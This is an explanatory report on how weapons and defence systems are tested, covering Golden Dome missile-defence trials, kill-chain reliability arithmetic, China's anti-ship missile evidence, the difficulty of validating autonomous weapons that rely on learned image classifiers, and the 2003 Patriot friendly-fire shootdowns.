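The existing homeland system is meant to stop a limited attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country against missiles of every kind, including those of Russia and China. Guetlein (2026), the general in charge, told senators that it would have to deal with decoys and with missiles that carry several warheads. He put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035.

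The first stage is less ambitious and would mostly connect and improve existing systems to deter an attack by a rogue state or a small strike aimed at killing the country's leaders, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Because this stage relies so much on existing systems, the combat record in the Middle East is more relevant to it than to GMD's interceptors.

The programme has held two major tests. Guetlein would say only that the first, in autumn 2025, hit its target and supported his approach to command and control, according to Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026). The second was in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Guetlein said it put more threats in the air than any earlier test there, and that his colleagues had prepared it in under six months. Defense Secretary Pete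 Hegseth said an autonomous system had "flawlessly" eliminated the incoming drones and cruise missiles, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026).

In DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, gives the tests a narrower purpose, which was to check software and new links between sensors and weapons. The shield depends on these links, so they are worth testing early. The June test also had several targets in the air, unlike any GMD intercept test. But drones and cruise missiles fly through the air at a small fraction of an intercontinental warhead's speed, so stopping them provides almost no evidence about whether a kill vehicle can find a warhead among decoys in space.

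The plans, as officials have described them, run as follows:

| When | Test |
|---|---|
| 2027 | A larger and more complex Golden Dome test |
| 2027 | A demonstration on the east coast of tracking and engaging hypersonic weapons |
| By summer 2028 | A further major test, under Guetlein's promise of one a year until the first delivery |
| 2028 | A prototype low-cost interceptor's first attempt at an interception, and an experimental flight of two kill vehicles for GMD's next interceptor |
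| 2029 | The first two flights of that complete interceptor |

Collins adds that the agency will provide smaller test opportunities at least every quarter, combining flight, ground and cyber tests. Frequent tests should expose faulty software and poor connections sooner. But the new GMD interceptor will not make its first complete flight until after the first stage of Golden Dome is due, so that stage will have to rely on the present interceptors against intercontinental missiles.

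The reported dates for Golden Dome have changed. *Pentagon schedules first major test for Golden Dome missile defense system* (Bertrand and Cohen, 2025) reported that the first major test would come just before the presidential election of November 2028. Guetlein now promises the first delivery in summer 2028. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that officials want an early version in the field by the end of 2027. NDTV Profit notes that the Pentagon's plan reportedly calls for only a demonstration in ideal conditions by the end of 2028.

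The outcome may depend on funding. The Pentagon requested $17.5 billion of the programme's fiscal 2027 funding through a separate budget bill, and only about $400 million through its ordinary budget. Guetlein warned in August that without the bill the programme would stop at what it had already built. Democrats, some of whom question the shield's cost and whether it is needed, take control of Congress in January.

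It is also unclear how closely independent testers will follow the work. Hegseth has cut most of the test office's staff. According to Defense Daily, Senator Mark Kelly asked him whether he did so because the office planned to oversee Golden Dome's tests, and Hegseth replied that his concerns were "not specific to Golden Dome" and cited years of delays. Guetlein's written statement to the Senate in April described the threat at length but contained no test plan. Lawmakers now want an integrated test plan with the fiscal 2028 budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

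## How is a whole chain from detection to strike assessed?

The early Golden Dome tests mainly checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. A long-range attack depends on similar links. A crew cannot use even an excellent anti-ship missile until somebody finds the ship, and the missile will miss if the ship has moved too far by the time it arrives. Planners call this sequence the kill chain and usually divide it into six stages: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Different organisations often own the equipment for different stages and test it separately, so somebody has to judge from their results whether the whole chain would work.

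### Six stages and their measures

Take a strike on a warship that is crossing open ocean several hundred miles from the launcher:

| Stage | Input | Output | The clock that is running | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar, radio or camera signals from a wide area | A contact that may be a ship | Time until the sensor looks at the same area again | Probability of detection |
| Fix | The contact | A position and an identity | Age of the contact | Location error |
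| Track | Repeated positions | Course, speed and a predicted position | Time since the last update | Track continuity, the share of time the track stays on the right ship |
| Target | The track, the commander's orders and a list of available weapons | An order to fire, with an aim point | Time needed to choose a weapon and approve the shot | Delay between track and order |
| Engage | The order and the aim point | A hit or a miss | Flight time | Probability of a hit |
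| Assess | Images and signals from after the strike | A decision on whether to fire again | Time before a surviving ship escapes or fires back | Share of damage assessments that are correct |

Some of these measures can mislead on their own. Operators can raise a radar's probability of detection by making it more sensitive, but it will then report more waves and fishing boats as warships, so testers have to count false alarms too. The delay in the targeting stage doesn't show whether staff chose the right target, and AI that recommends targets needs separate tests for that.

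A hit may also leave the ship able to fight. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* describes how American planners estimate damage from data on the accuracy of delivery, the target's vulnerability and the weapon's characteristics, including its reliability. For example, if a missile works 95 per cent of the time, hits 90 per cent of the time when it works, and disables the ship 70 per cent of the time when it hits, it has about a 60 per cent chance of disabling the ship. The programme also supplies software for measuring precise coordinates and helping analysts assess damage, and in fiscal 2025 it released its first reference cards on damage to ships.

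### Multiplying the stages

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of its stages, each calculated on the condition that the earlier stages have succeeded:

P(success) = P(find) × P(fix | find) × P(track | find, fix) × … × P(assess | all five earlier stages)

The vertical bar means "given". If each of the six chances is 90 per cent, the chain succeeds 53 per cent of the time. Disabling the ship takes only the first five stages, which all succeed 59 per cent of the time. A mistake in the sixth stage either wastes missiles on a disabled ship or leaves a working one alone.

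The same arithmetic applied to the parts of a missile, but it works for a kill chain only if testers give each stage the kind of input the previous stage would really deliver. If they tell a missile crew exactly where the target is, they measure how well the missile performs after a perfect fix and track. In war the position might be several kilometres out, which would lower the missile's chance of a hit.

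Pooling results from different conditions causes another error. Suppose every stage succeeds 99 per cent of the time without jamming and 81 per cent with it, and testers run equal numbers of trials in each condition.

| Condition | Each stage | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 99% | 94% |
| Jamming | 81% | 28% |
| Pooled results, multiplied as if independent | 90% | 53% |

The 53 per cent figure is wrong for both conditions. It is also too low for an equal mix of the two, in which the chain would succeed 61 per cent of the time because the stages tend to succeed or fail together. A planner who expects a capable enemy to jam every mission needs the 28 per cent figure.

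The error is harder to notice when different organisations test different stages. If three stages were tested only without jamming and the other three only with it, multiplying the results would give 52 per cent, although the real chain would never face that combination. Testers can avoid this by recording the conditions of every trial and multiplying only results from matching conditions.

Planners also try to provide several routes from sensor to weapon, which they call a kill web. If two independent chains each succeed 53 per cent of the time, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one works. If jamming lowers each chain's success rate to 28 per cent, that chance falls to 49 per cent. As with interceptors fired at one missile, the extra route helps less if a single fault can block both, for example because they use the same satellite link.

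### When every stage works and the missile misses

Suppose a satellite fixes the position of a ship travelling at 30 knots, or about 0.93 kilometres a minute. Analysts identify the ship, headquarters approves the strike, a crew prepares the missile, and the missile flies to the reported position. Each step takes the full ten minutes allowed. When the missile arrives, the position is 40 minutes old and the ship may be 37 kilometres away. If the missile's seeker can search only within 20 kilometres of the reported position, it would not detect a ship at that distance, even though every stage had passed its test.

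The crew could aim at the ship's predicted position, which works well if the ship holds its course. But if the ship turned round just after the fix, it would be 74 kilometres from that position. The area to search grows with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay quadruples the area.

In this example, the whole sequence must take less than 22 minutes, or the force must send the missile a newer position in flight. If that position is ten minutes old on impact, the ship will be at most 9 kilometres from the aim point. But to send the update, the force must still be tracking the ship and have a radio link to the missile, and the enemy can attack both.

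A chain can be fast enough on average and still sometimes deliver the missile too late. Suppose the force cuts each of the four steps to an average of four minutes, with normally distributed delays and a standard deviation of two minutes. The total now averages 16 minutes. If the delays vary independently, the missile arrives too late about 8 per cent of the time. If an overloaded network slows all four steps together, this rises to about 24 per cent. Separate trials of each step would produce the same figures in both cases, so testers have to time complete runs.

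### Faults at the joins

Some faults are invisible until two systems exchange data:

- The clocks in two systems differ by 30 seconds, which misplaces a fast ship by nearly half a kilometre.
- Two sensors report slightly different positions for one ship, and the network displays two ships.
- An analyst marks a contact as a "possible warship", but the receiving system has no field for doubt and displays "warship".
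- Secrecy rules keep a sensor's data off the network that the launcher uses, so somebody has to retype the coordinates.

Each system could meet its own specification and pass its own tests.

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 bomber in Afghanistan struck its own side, killing three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. American defence officials later said that an air controller had used a satellite navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position, then changed the receiver's battery. When the receiver restarted, it displayed its own position, and he passed those coordinates to the bomber. The receiver, the aircraft and the bomb all worked as designed, so the strike would have counted as a success in a test of the bomb's accuracy.

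### Putting separate tests together

Testers can look for such faults by writing out a mission thread, a description of one mission from beginning to end that lists every system, operator and message in order. They can then see which connections exist, what has to cross each one, and by when. The Pentagon's Joint Test and Evaluation programme, which develops and tests new tactics and procedures, combines mission threads with military exercises, according to DOT&E.

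They can then record the output of one stage and feed it into the next. Recordings are easy to replay, so testers can run the same data through two versions of the software and compare the results. But a recording cannot respond to what people do, such as an operator's request for the satellite to take another look at a doubtful contact. Testers can also inject simulated targets into live equipment, so that a pilot in flight sees them on the aircraft's displays.

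Linked test ranges allow real equipment in different places to take part in one scenario. A radar on one range can follow a drone while a missile crew on another acts on the radar's data. The test office supports the Joint Mission Environment Test Capability, a programme that builds these connections. But if the ranges exchange data over a fast, reliable cable and the forces would use radios and satellites in war, the test will understate the delays.

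When a long chain fails, analysts also need to find out where. DOT&E wants the Pentagon to collect position and timing data consistently across ranges, aircraft and weapons, so that analysts can reconstruct what happened. Without a common clock, they may be unable to tell whether a track reached the launcher late or the crew was slow to act on it.

Exercises involve many more people and systems than most tests. SIGNAL Media's *Tightening the Kill Chain* describes Bamboo Eagle 26-1, an exercise held in February 2026 with about 10,000 people and 150 aircraft from the United States, Britain and Australia. One aim was to find weak links between sensors and weapons. The organisers combined real flights with simulator crews and computer-generated threats, and spread the force over more than 15 locations.

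An exercise on this scale can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. It is weaker evidence that a chain is reliable, because the organisers design it partly to train people. One organiser praised being able to pause and restart the simulated parts to reinforce important decisions. Pausing is useful for teaching, but it can also let a chain finish when it would otherwise have run out of time. The exercise's leader called readiness the most important gain, and the article gives no count of successful simulated strikes.

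Smaller events can concentrate on a few connections between systems. In February 2026 the US Army held Ivy Sting 4, a test of its new command network, after arranging two-way data exchange between Army and Marine Corps systems. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the lead contractor, Anduril, counted 48 connected nodes from other parts of the armed forces, mainly the Marines. Connecting them is a necessary first step, but the count does not measure how often the right message would arrive in time.

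### Firing at the end of the chain

The armed forces occasionally run a whole chain and fire a real missile at the end. On 16 July 2025, during an exercise in Australia, a US Army unit sank a target at sea with a Standard Missile-6. Koester (2025), in *Joint Warfighting Assessment 25 experiments with transformation*, reports that the strike "validated" the targeting and command links between the unit and the rest of the force. The strike showed that every join it used worked at least once, but one success in one attempt supports a lower bound of only 5 per cent on the chain's reliability.

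In March 2025, US Navy F/A-18 jets fired a larger salvo of seven Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles at a moving target at sea. DOT&E reports that the kill chain participants, launch conditions and scenario were more realistic and more demanding than in earlier tests. It is putting the results in a classified report. Seven missiles provide a fair amount of evidence about the missile, but if they all relied on one track and one order to fire, the salvo tested the stages before launch only once.

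Until then, all of that programme's live shots had taken place in benign weather and against little opposition. The Navy planned to use simulation to cover harsher conditions, but the simulation was not yet accredited. The Navy had also tried to fire a missile with a live warhead in July 2024 but did not collect the data it needed, and it intended to try again in fiscal 2026.

Progress on the missile does not guarantee progress on the sensors that have to find its targets. The Navy's MQ-4C Triton is a large patrol drone, and one of its main jobs is to pick up radio and radar signals. DOT&E says its effectiveness at this job "remains unknown". The Navy had not demonstrated a reliable way to extract the signals data from the aircraft, or fully carried out its plan for processing and distributing them. The missile can still be used without the drone because other sensors can also find ships,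 but the drone's detections are of little use to a missile crew until the data reach somebody who can act on them.

### China's anti-ship ballistic missiles

Outsiders have much less evidence for judging China's ability to strike ships. On 26 August 2020 China fired ballistic missiles into the South China Sea near Hainan and the Paracel Islands. According to CSIS's *China Launches Antiship Ballistic Missiles in Test*, Chinese reports described two missiles. A DF-26B, with an estimated range of 4,000 kilometres, was launched from Qinghai in the north-west, and a DF-21D, with a range of up to 1,550 kilometres, was launched from Zhejiang on the east coast. American intelligence sources counted four missiles, all medium-range.

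Both types can reportedly hit moving ships, but at the time nobody had publicly disclosed a live test against one. Ankit Panda, an expert on nuclear strategy, said that outsiders did not know whether the target had been moving, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Condemns China Drills After Reported ‘Carrier Killer’ Missile Test*. In November 2020 Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese officer, said that both missiles had hit a moving vessel near the Paracels. The War Zone, citing the South China Morning Post, repeated the claim with the caveat "if true". RSIS's *China’s Ballistic Missiles and Uncertainty At Sea* (2020) said it was unclear why the claim came nearly three months late and suggested that the motive was propaganda.

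American officials later confirmed part of Wang's account. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who led US forces in the region, told senators that China had conducted "coordinated" DF-21D launches, according to Business Insider. The Pentagon's annual report on China's forces has since stated that China fired at a moving target in 2020. This makes Wang's account more plausible but doesn't show that the target was hit.

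If Wang is right, the missiles can find and hit a moving ship once they get close enough to it. That would be an important achievement, because a warhead descending at several kilometres a second has little time to search and steer. Two hits in two launches give a lower bound of 22 per cent on the missiles' reliability, but if China fired four missiles and only two hit, the bound falls to about 10 per cent.

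Even two confirmed hits would reveal little about the first three stages. China provided the target ship, so the testers could have known its route in advance or received its position by radio. The public accounts do not show which sensors supplied the aim point, how old the position was at launch, or whether anyone updated it in flight. They also give no sign that the target tried to jam the missiles, use decoys or dodge.

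Erickson (2017), in *Chinese Anti-Ship Ballistic Missile Development and Counter-intervention Efforts*, told a congressional commission that China had two working types of missile but was still "developing and proving" the reconnaissance system needed to target them in realistic conditions. By December 2025, Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Missile*, called China the first major power in anti-ship ballistic missiles. The Pentagon had just reported that China had fielded a conventionally armed missile of intercontinental range. Firing from longer range makes the timing harder because the target ship can move farther during the missile's flight. At 30 knots, a ship can travel more than 18 kilometres in 20 minutes.

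China has also launched many satellites that could help find ships. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that Yaogan-30 satellites are thought to locate ships by comparing the arrival times and angles of the ships' radio signals. A ship that stops transmitting would be much harder to find this way. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have also reported tracking moving ships with a radar satellite in a much higher orbit, which can watch one region for long periods. Their position errors were slightly larger than in their simulation, mainly because orbit errors and the atmosphere also affect real measurements.

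China may have tested tracking despite the lack of public evidence. Its forces can practise finding, fixing and tracking real American warships whenever these sail in the western Pacific, without firing anything. They may therefore have far more experience with these stages than with hitting ships. But most of that practice takes place in peacetime, when ships transmit more freely and nobody attacks satellites or jams their links. A high success rate in those conditions may be like the 99 per cent in the jamming example.

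Analysts disagree about how vulnerable this leaves American ships. Asia Times cites Seth Jones of CSIS, who argued in May 2026 that carriers and destroyers are highly exposed to large missile salvos. It also cites Jonathan Caverley, who wrote in 2025 that long-range strikes on moving carrier groups need an unbroken chain of sensors and communications. Jones's point matters most once that chain has brought missiles to the right area of sea.

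Much therefore depends on how many alternatives China has when one sensor or link fails. Breaking any one stage stops a single chain, but a network of satellites, aircraft and ships may provide another route. An American admiral still has good reason to plan as though the chain will work, since underestimating it could lead to the loss of a carrier. A Chinese planner who has to count on sinking that carrier needs much stronger evidence than the 2020 launches alone provide.

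### Chains that cross the services

The United States has full access to its own equipment but still finds it hard to test chains that run from one armed service to another. In one example of such a chain, given in Stars and Stripes (2025), Navy ships or Air Force jets detect a target and ground forces strike it. The Pentagon calls its strategy for connecting forces this way Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In April 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon had no comprehensive framework for monitoring progress on the strategy.

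One part of that strategy is the Joint Fires Network, developed for US Indo-Pacific Command. It combines targeting data from different sources into a shared picture and helps commanders decide which unit should attack which target. Lockheed Martin (2024), which supplied some of the software, describes the Valiant Shield exercise of June 2024 as the first test of the initial prototype. The company said it had "successfully integrated" its software, which does not show that the network would help missiles hit their targets.

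In October 2025 the Air Force set up an office, with staff from several services, to turn the prototype Joint Fires Network into a permanent programme. *C3BM takes lead on Joint Fires Network* (Blumenstein, 2026), an Air Force article, says that the network "outperforms legacy networks" but gives no measurements. The office is using a procedure meant to deliver new software quickly. Faster updates can fix faults sooner, but each one can also change a connection between systems that testers have already checked, so they need to rerun the important mission threads.

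A GAO report of February 2026 described a system for coordinating attacks across the services that languished after its prototype stage with Indo-Pacific Command and was then due to pass to the Air Force, according to The Washington Times (2026). This description matches the Joint Fires Network. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had led the prototyping. The services opposed giving that office control over their budgets for new technology, arguing that it would cause delays and restrict their autonomy. Without that control, a central office can design a link between two services but has to persuade both to pay for it.

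The test office sent two reports on the Joint Fires Network to Senate appropriators in fiscal 2025. Its public annual report lists them as complete but does not give their findings. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Training for the Joint Fires Network Workforce* (2026), a 27 April memorandum, announced a review of how well the Pentagon had trained operators from all the services to use the network for targeting and fire control. Training affects the whole chain because an operator who misreads the shared picture can send a working missile to the wrong place.

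A more basic obstacle is that the test ranges lack the "operationally representative command and control networks" that DOT&E says the Pentagon needs to test long-range chains that depend on networks. These would connect American sensors to weapons across different services, networks and classification levels, using any mixture of live, recorded and simulated parts. Until the ranges have them, testers can use the real sensor and the real missile but may have to put a substitute between them, in place of the American equipment whose connections most need testing.

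DOT&E also wants the simulations now being built for long-range kill chains to include jamming and cyber attacks. Without these attacks, a simulation could model each sensor and missile accurately but would predict only how the chain would perform against an enemy that did not interfere with the network.

The test office has begun to coordinate assessments of kill chains that involve several services. This fills a gap, because testing is usually organised by programme and the connection between two programmes can be left out of both test plans. But the work needs people who understand several programmes. GAO reported in June 2026 that, after the previous year's cuts, the office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

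## Why is it harder to generalise from tests of an autonomous weapon?

In the kill chains described so far, people decide what a contact is and whether to attack it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Testers therefore have to judge software that does the work of a trained observer in whatever surroundings it meets. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It adds that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the people who design, build and test the weapon, because no operator is in continuous control.

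### A gyroscope and a classifier

Missile engineers can predict accuracy on a route they have never flown because they know what causes the errors. If a gyroscope drifts slightly at 10 degrees Celsius and slightly more at 30, they have good physical reasons to expect a drift somewhere in between at 20. Unexpected physical effects can still occur, such as the vibration that disrupted a missile defence kill vehicle in 2010, but engineers know from physics which quantities to measure.

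A weapon that recognises targets by camera usually relies on machine learning. Developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong answers until it has learned its own procedure. The result is an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a class such as "tank" or "lorry". Even a small picture of 200 by 200 pixels contains 40,000 brightness values. The classifier combines these using stored numbers called parameters, then chooses the class with the highest score. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), some vision models have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation. Nobody can therefore find out what the classifier looks for just by reading them.

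An autonomous weapon's classifier may rely on the wrong features. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood on sand and most of the lorries on roads, the classifier may tell them apart by the ground. Developers usually keep some pictures back for testing, but these would show the same tanks on the same sand, so the classifier would still score well. The torpedo's depth recorder at Newport hid a fault in much the same way, because it shared the error it was supposed to detect.

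The guidebook lists further difficulties, including sensitivity to small changes in the input, and concludes that together they make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests. It does not apply this conclusion to programs whose rules people have written out, which it calls "just software". Those programs are also hard to test, but people can inspect their rules.

### Between two successful tests

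A learned classifier's score can be high at both ends of a range of conditions and low in the middle. If the classifier only added up weighted pixel values, a blend of two pictures would always score between them, but learned classifiers are more complex. Pictures taken in intermediate conditions are also not blends of the pictures taken at either end.

A weapon might recognise a missile launcher by its outline and the heat of its engine, and need a total of 50 points of evidence to do so. At noon the outline provides 70 points and the heat 10. At midnight the outline provides none and the heat 80. At dusk the faded outline provides 25 points, and the heat provides only 5 because the vehicle and the ground are at nearly the same temperature. The weapon therefore passes tests at noon and midnight but misses the launcher at dusk.

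An engineer who knows that vehicles and ground can match in temperature around sunset would schedule a trial then. With a learned classifier, the engineer may not know which cues matter, and so may not know where to look for the gap. Ordinary changes can open such gaps:

| What changes | Effect on the picture | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Snow or rubble replaces the background in the training pictures | The classifier relied on the background and misses the tank |
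| Weather and light | Dust lowers contrast, and a low sun lengthens shadows | A lorry and its shadow together look like a launcher |
| Sensor | A new camera has a different resolution, or the lens is dirty | Details that the classifier relied on disappear |
| Enemy disguise | Nets, panels and decoys alter outlines and heat | The weapon attacks a decoy and ignores the real launcher |

A classifier trained on four kinds of vehicle will put a fifth kind into one of those four classes, unless its designers gave it a way to reject unfamiliar objects. An enemy that finds a working disguise will use it on every vehicle it can.

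### Combinations of conditions

Testing every combination of these changes could take years. Suppose testers identify ten factors, such as background, light, dust, range and viewing angle, and choose five levels of each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, they would need more than 18 years to test each combination once.

Testers usually reduce the number of trials through pairwise testing, in which every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors with five levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Each trial covers one combination from every pair, so the plan needs at least 25 trials, and 45 trials are enough with a good design.

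| Number of factors considered together | Combinations of levels | Largest share that 45 trials can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 131,250 | 7% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% |

Pairwise testing works well if most faults depend on one or two factors, as many ordinary software bugs do. It works poorly for a classifier that fails only when snow, a low sun and camouflage netting coincide, because the test plan omits at least 64 per cent of three-way combinations. Many pairs also occur only once in the plan, and if a pair causes an error one time in five, a single trial has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. The plan also cannot include a factor nobody thought of, or a setting that falls between two of the chosen levels.

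A classifier that handles 100 pictures a second could process one picture for each of the 9.8 million combinations in about 27 hours. But most of the pictures would have to be artificial. The result would then depend on how well the program that generated them had been validated, and a classifier can respond to small differences between real and artificial pictures that no human reviewer would notice.

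### Errors that are rare and grave

Attacking a bus would kill its passengers, which is worse than wasting a weapon by missing a launcher, so commanders will want to know that wrongful engagements are very rare. By the formula used for missile launches, it takes about 30,000 trials with no wrongful engagements to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a weapon makes fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. If one occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 47,000. Running 30,000 live trials at 20 a day would take more than four years.

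Even one chance in 10,000 of attacking a civilian vehicle may be too high. At that rate, a weapon that passes 50 civilian vehicles on each mission would make about five wrongful attacks in 1,000 missions.

The trials also have to be independent and representative. If testers film 300 vehicles for 100 frames each, and the frames of each vehicle are nearly alike, they have closer to 300 trials than 30,000. Even with no errors, 300 trials can rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent. An overall average can also hide a dangerous minority of cases. If one encounter in a hundred is with an ambulance, a representative set of 30,000 includes about 300 ambulances, and a perfect record on those cannot rule out an error rate of up to 1 per cent for ambulances.

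The pairwise plan helps testers find faults, but it cannot estimate how often those faults will occur in use, because it tests rare conditions as much as common ones and so its trials are not representative. Even if they were, the failure rate could still be about 6 per cent after forty-five successes.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

Engineers met this problem long before weapons used learned classifiers. In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing could not establish the reliability that aircraft controls and similar systems need. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, but they produce failures only when certain inputs arrive, so the failures look random to the user.

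Suppose a system must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

One apparent shortcut was to test a program, fix each fault and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

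The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the system runs once a second, the chance that two fail together in a given hour is only about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Engineers have good reason to assume that electrically isolated hardware components wear out independently, but programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Testers cannot confirm independence at the required level, because that would take as long as testing the whole system.

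Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. A weapon that makes only a few firing decisions a day could also be tested quickly if recorded scenes were available, and one error in 10,000 decisions is a much looser requirement than theirs. Replaying 30,000 scenes at that speed would take 50 minutes. But it would be hard to collect 30,000 independent scenes that represent a future war and to establish the ground truth for each.

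A weapon that searches continuously has many chances to make a wrong detection. At ten frames a second, it examines 36,000 frames in an hour. If each frame independently carried a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong detection, the weapon would have about a 3.5 per cent chance of making at least one every hour.

### Ways around the argument

Many specialists accepted the basic point. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest", and Ladkin (2005) advised engineers to stop claiming very low failure rates that they could not demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's defence research laboratory, was more optimistic. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful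 case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so an engineer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

One alternative to a single test score is an assurance case, which combines test results with analysis of the design, records of faults, and limits on how the weapon may be used. If the weapon relies on a learned classifier, the weakest premise in the assurance case is usually that the test images resemble those the weapon's sensors will capture in war.

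For some components, engineers can go further than testing by using formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification for every possible input. They might prove that a weapon's release mechanism stays locked whenever the weapon's reported position is outside an approved area, but the proof would not show that the reported position was correct. They could not prove in the same way that a classifier recognises every tank, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a tank looks like in 40,000 pixels.

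Designers can add a small, proven monitor that checks the complicated classifier's decisions and blocks forbidden actions, an arrangement called runtime assurance. Suppose the classifier picks a target outside the approved area in one decision in 1,000, and engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor has any flaw. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to whether the monitor is flawed, the chance of an attack outside the area is at most one in 100,000 per decision. Testing alone would need about 300,000 failure-free trials to support that figure. However, the 1 per cent is the engineers' judgment about the proof and its assumptions.

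Commanders can also limit the conditions of use. Cutting each of the ten factors from five levels to two reduces the number of combinations from 9.8 million to 1,024. A weapon approved only for attacking warships on the open sea in daylight needs much less evidence than one approved for any road in any season. Such limits work only if someone can tell when the weapon is operating outside them. A clock and a position receiver can enforce limits on time and place, but an unfamiliar disguise may go undetected.

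### Updates and groups of machines

Every repair creates a new program, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials starts again from zero. With ordinary software, engineers can often show that a change affects only one part and retest mainly that part, but retraining a classifier can alter all its parameters. An old version might get 200 of 10,000 test pictures wrong and a new version only 100, with 60 of those 100 errors on pictures the old version got right. The new version is better on average, but some of what users learned about when to trust the old one no longer applies.

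Testers should replay stored pictures after every update, since this takes little effort. But if developers use the failures to train the next version, the stored pictures are no longer an independent test, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

Using several machines together adds more conditions to test, because each machine's movements change what the others see and do. Twenty drones, for example, form 190 pairs. Two drones may each leave a target to the other, or both attack it. More seriously, one drone may mistake a bus for a launcher and broadcast the bus's position, and the others may treat the message as confirmation that it is a launcher.

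A majority vote among drones is much less reliable when the drones make the same mistakes. If three drones each misidentify a vehicle 1 per cent of the time, independently, at least two of them will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. If all three run the same classifier and see the vehicle from similar angles, they may make the same mistakes, which would keep the rate close to one in 100. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, even programs written separately did not fail independently, so identical copies are even less likely to.

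### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The record of the US Army's Patriot air defence system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how automated identification can fail when unusual conditions coincide. Patriot did not use a learned classifier at the time, though, and its crews could decide whether to fire.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery near the Iraqi border was watching for ballistic missiles. When the second Tornado began to descend, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules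 of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power, although it appeared to the crew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were also too broad, and a descending Tornado met them. According to the official report reproduced in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, programmers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the board of inquiry thought they should have used the known threat from Iraq.

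The battery was also new to the theatre. Its operators had only recently finished training, and vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, as FlightGlobal reported later. It was therefore working without its normal links to other units, which the army called autonomous mode. The term did not mean that the computer fired by itself. Without those links, the crew had lost one of the best ways to check the computer's output.

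On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the system's radar. Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News, and an official review called the system a "substantial success".

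That review came from a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. According to SpaceNews, it found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification equipment and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the underlying weakness was "not exactly a surprise" to the task force, and that its members were puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

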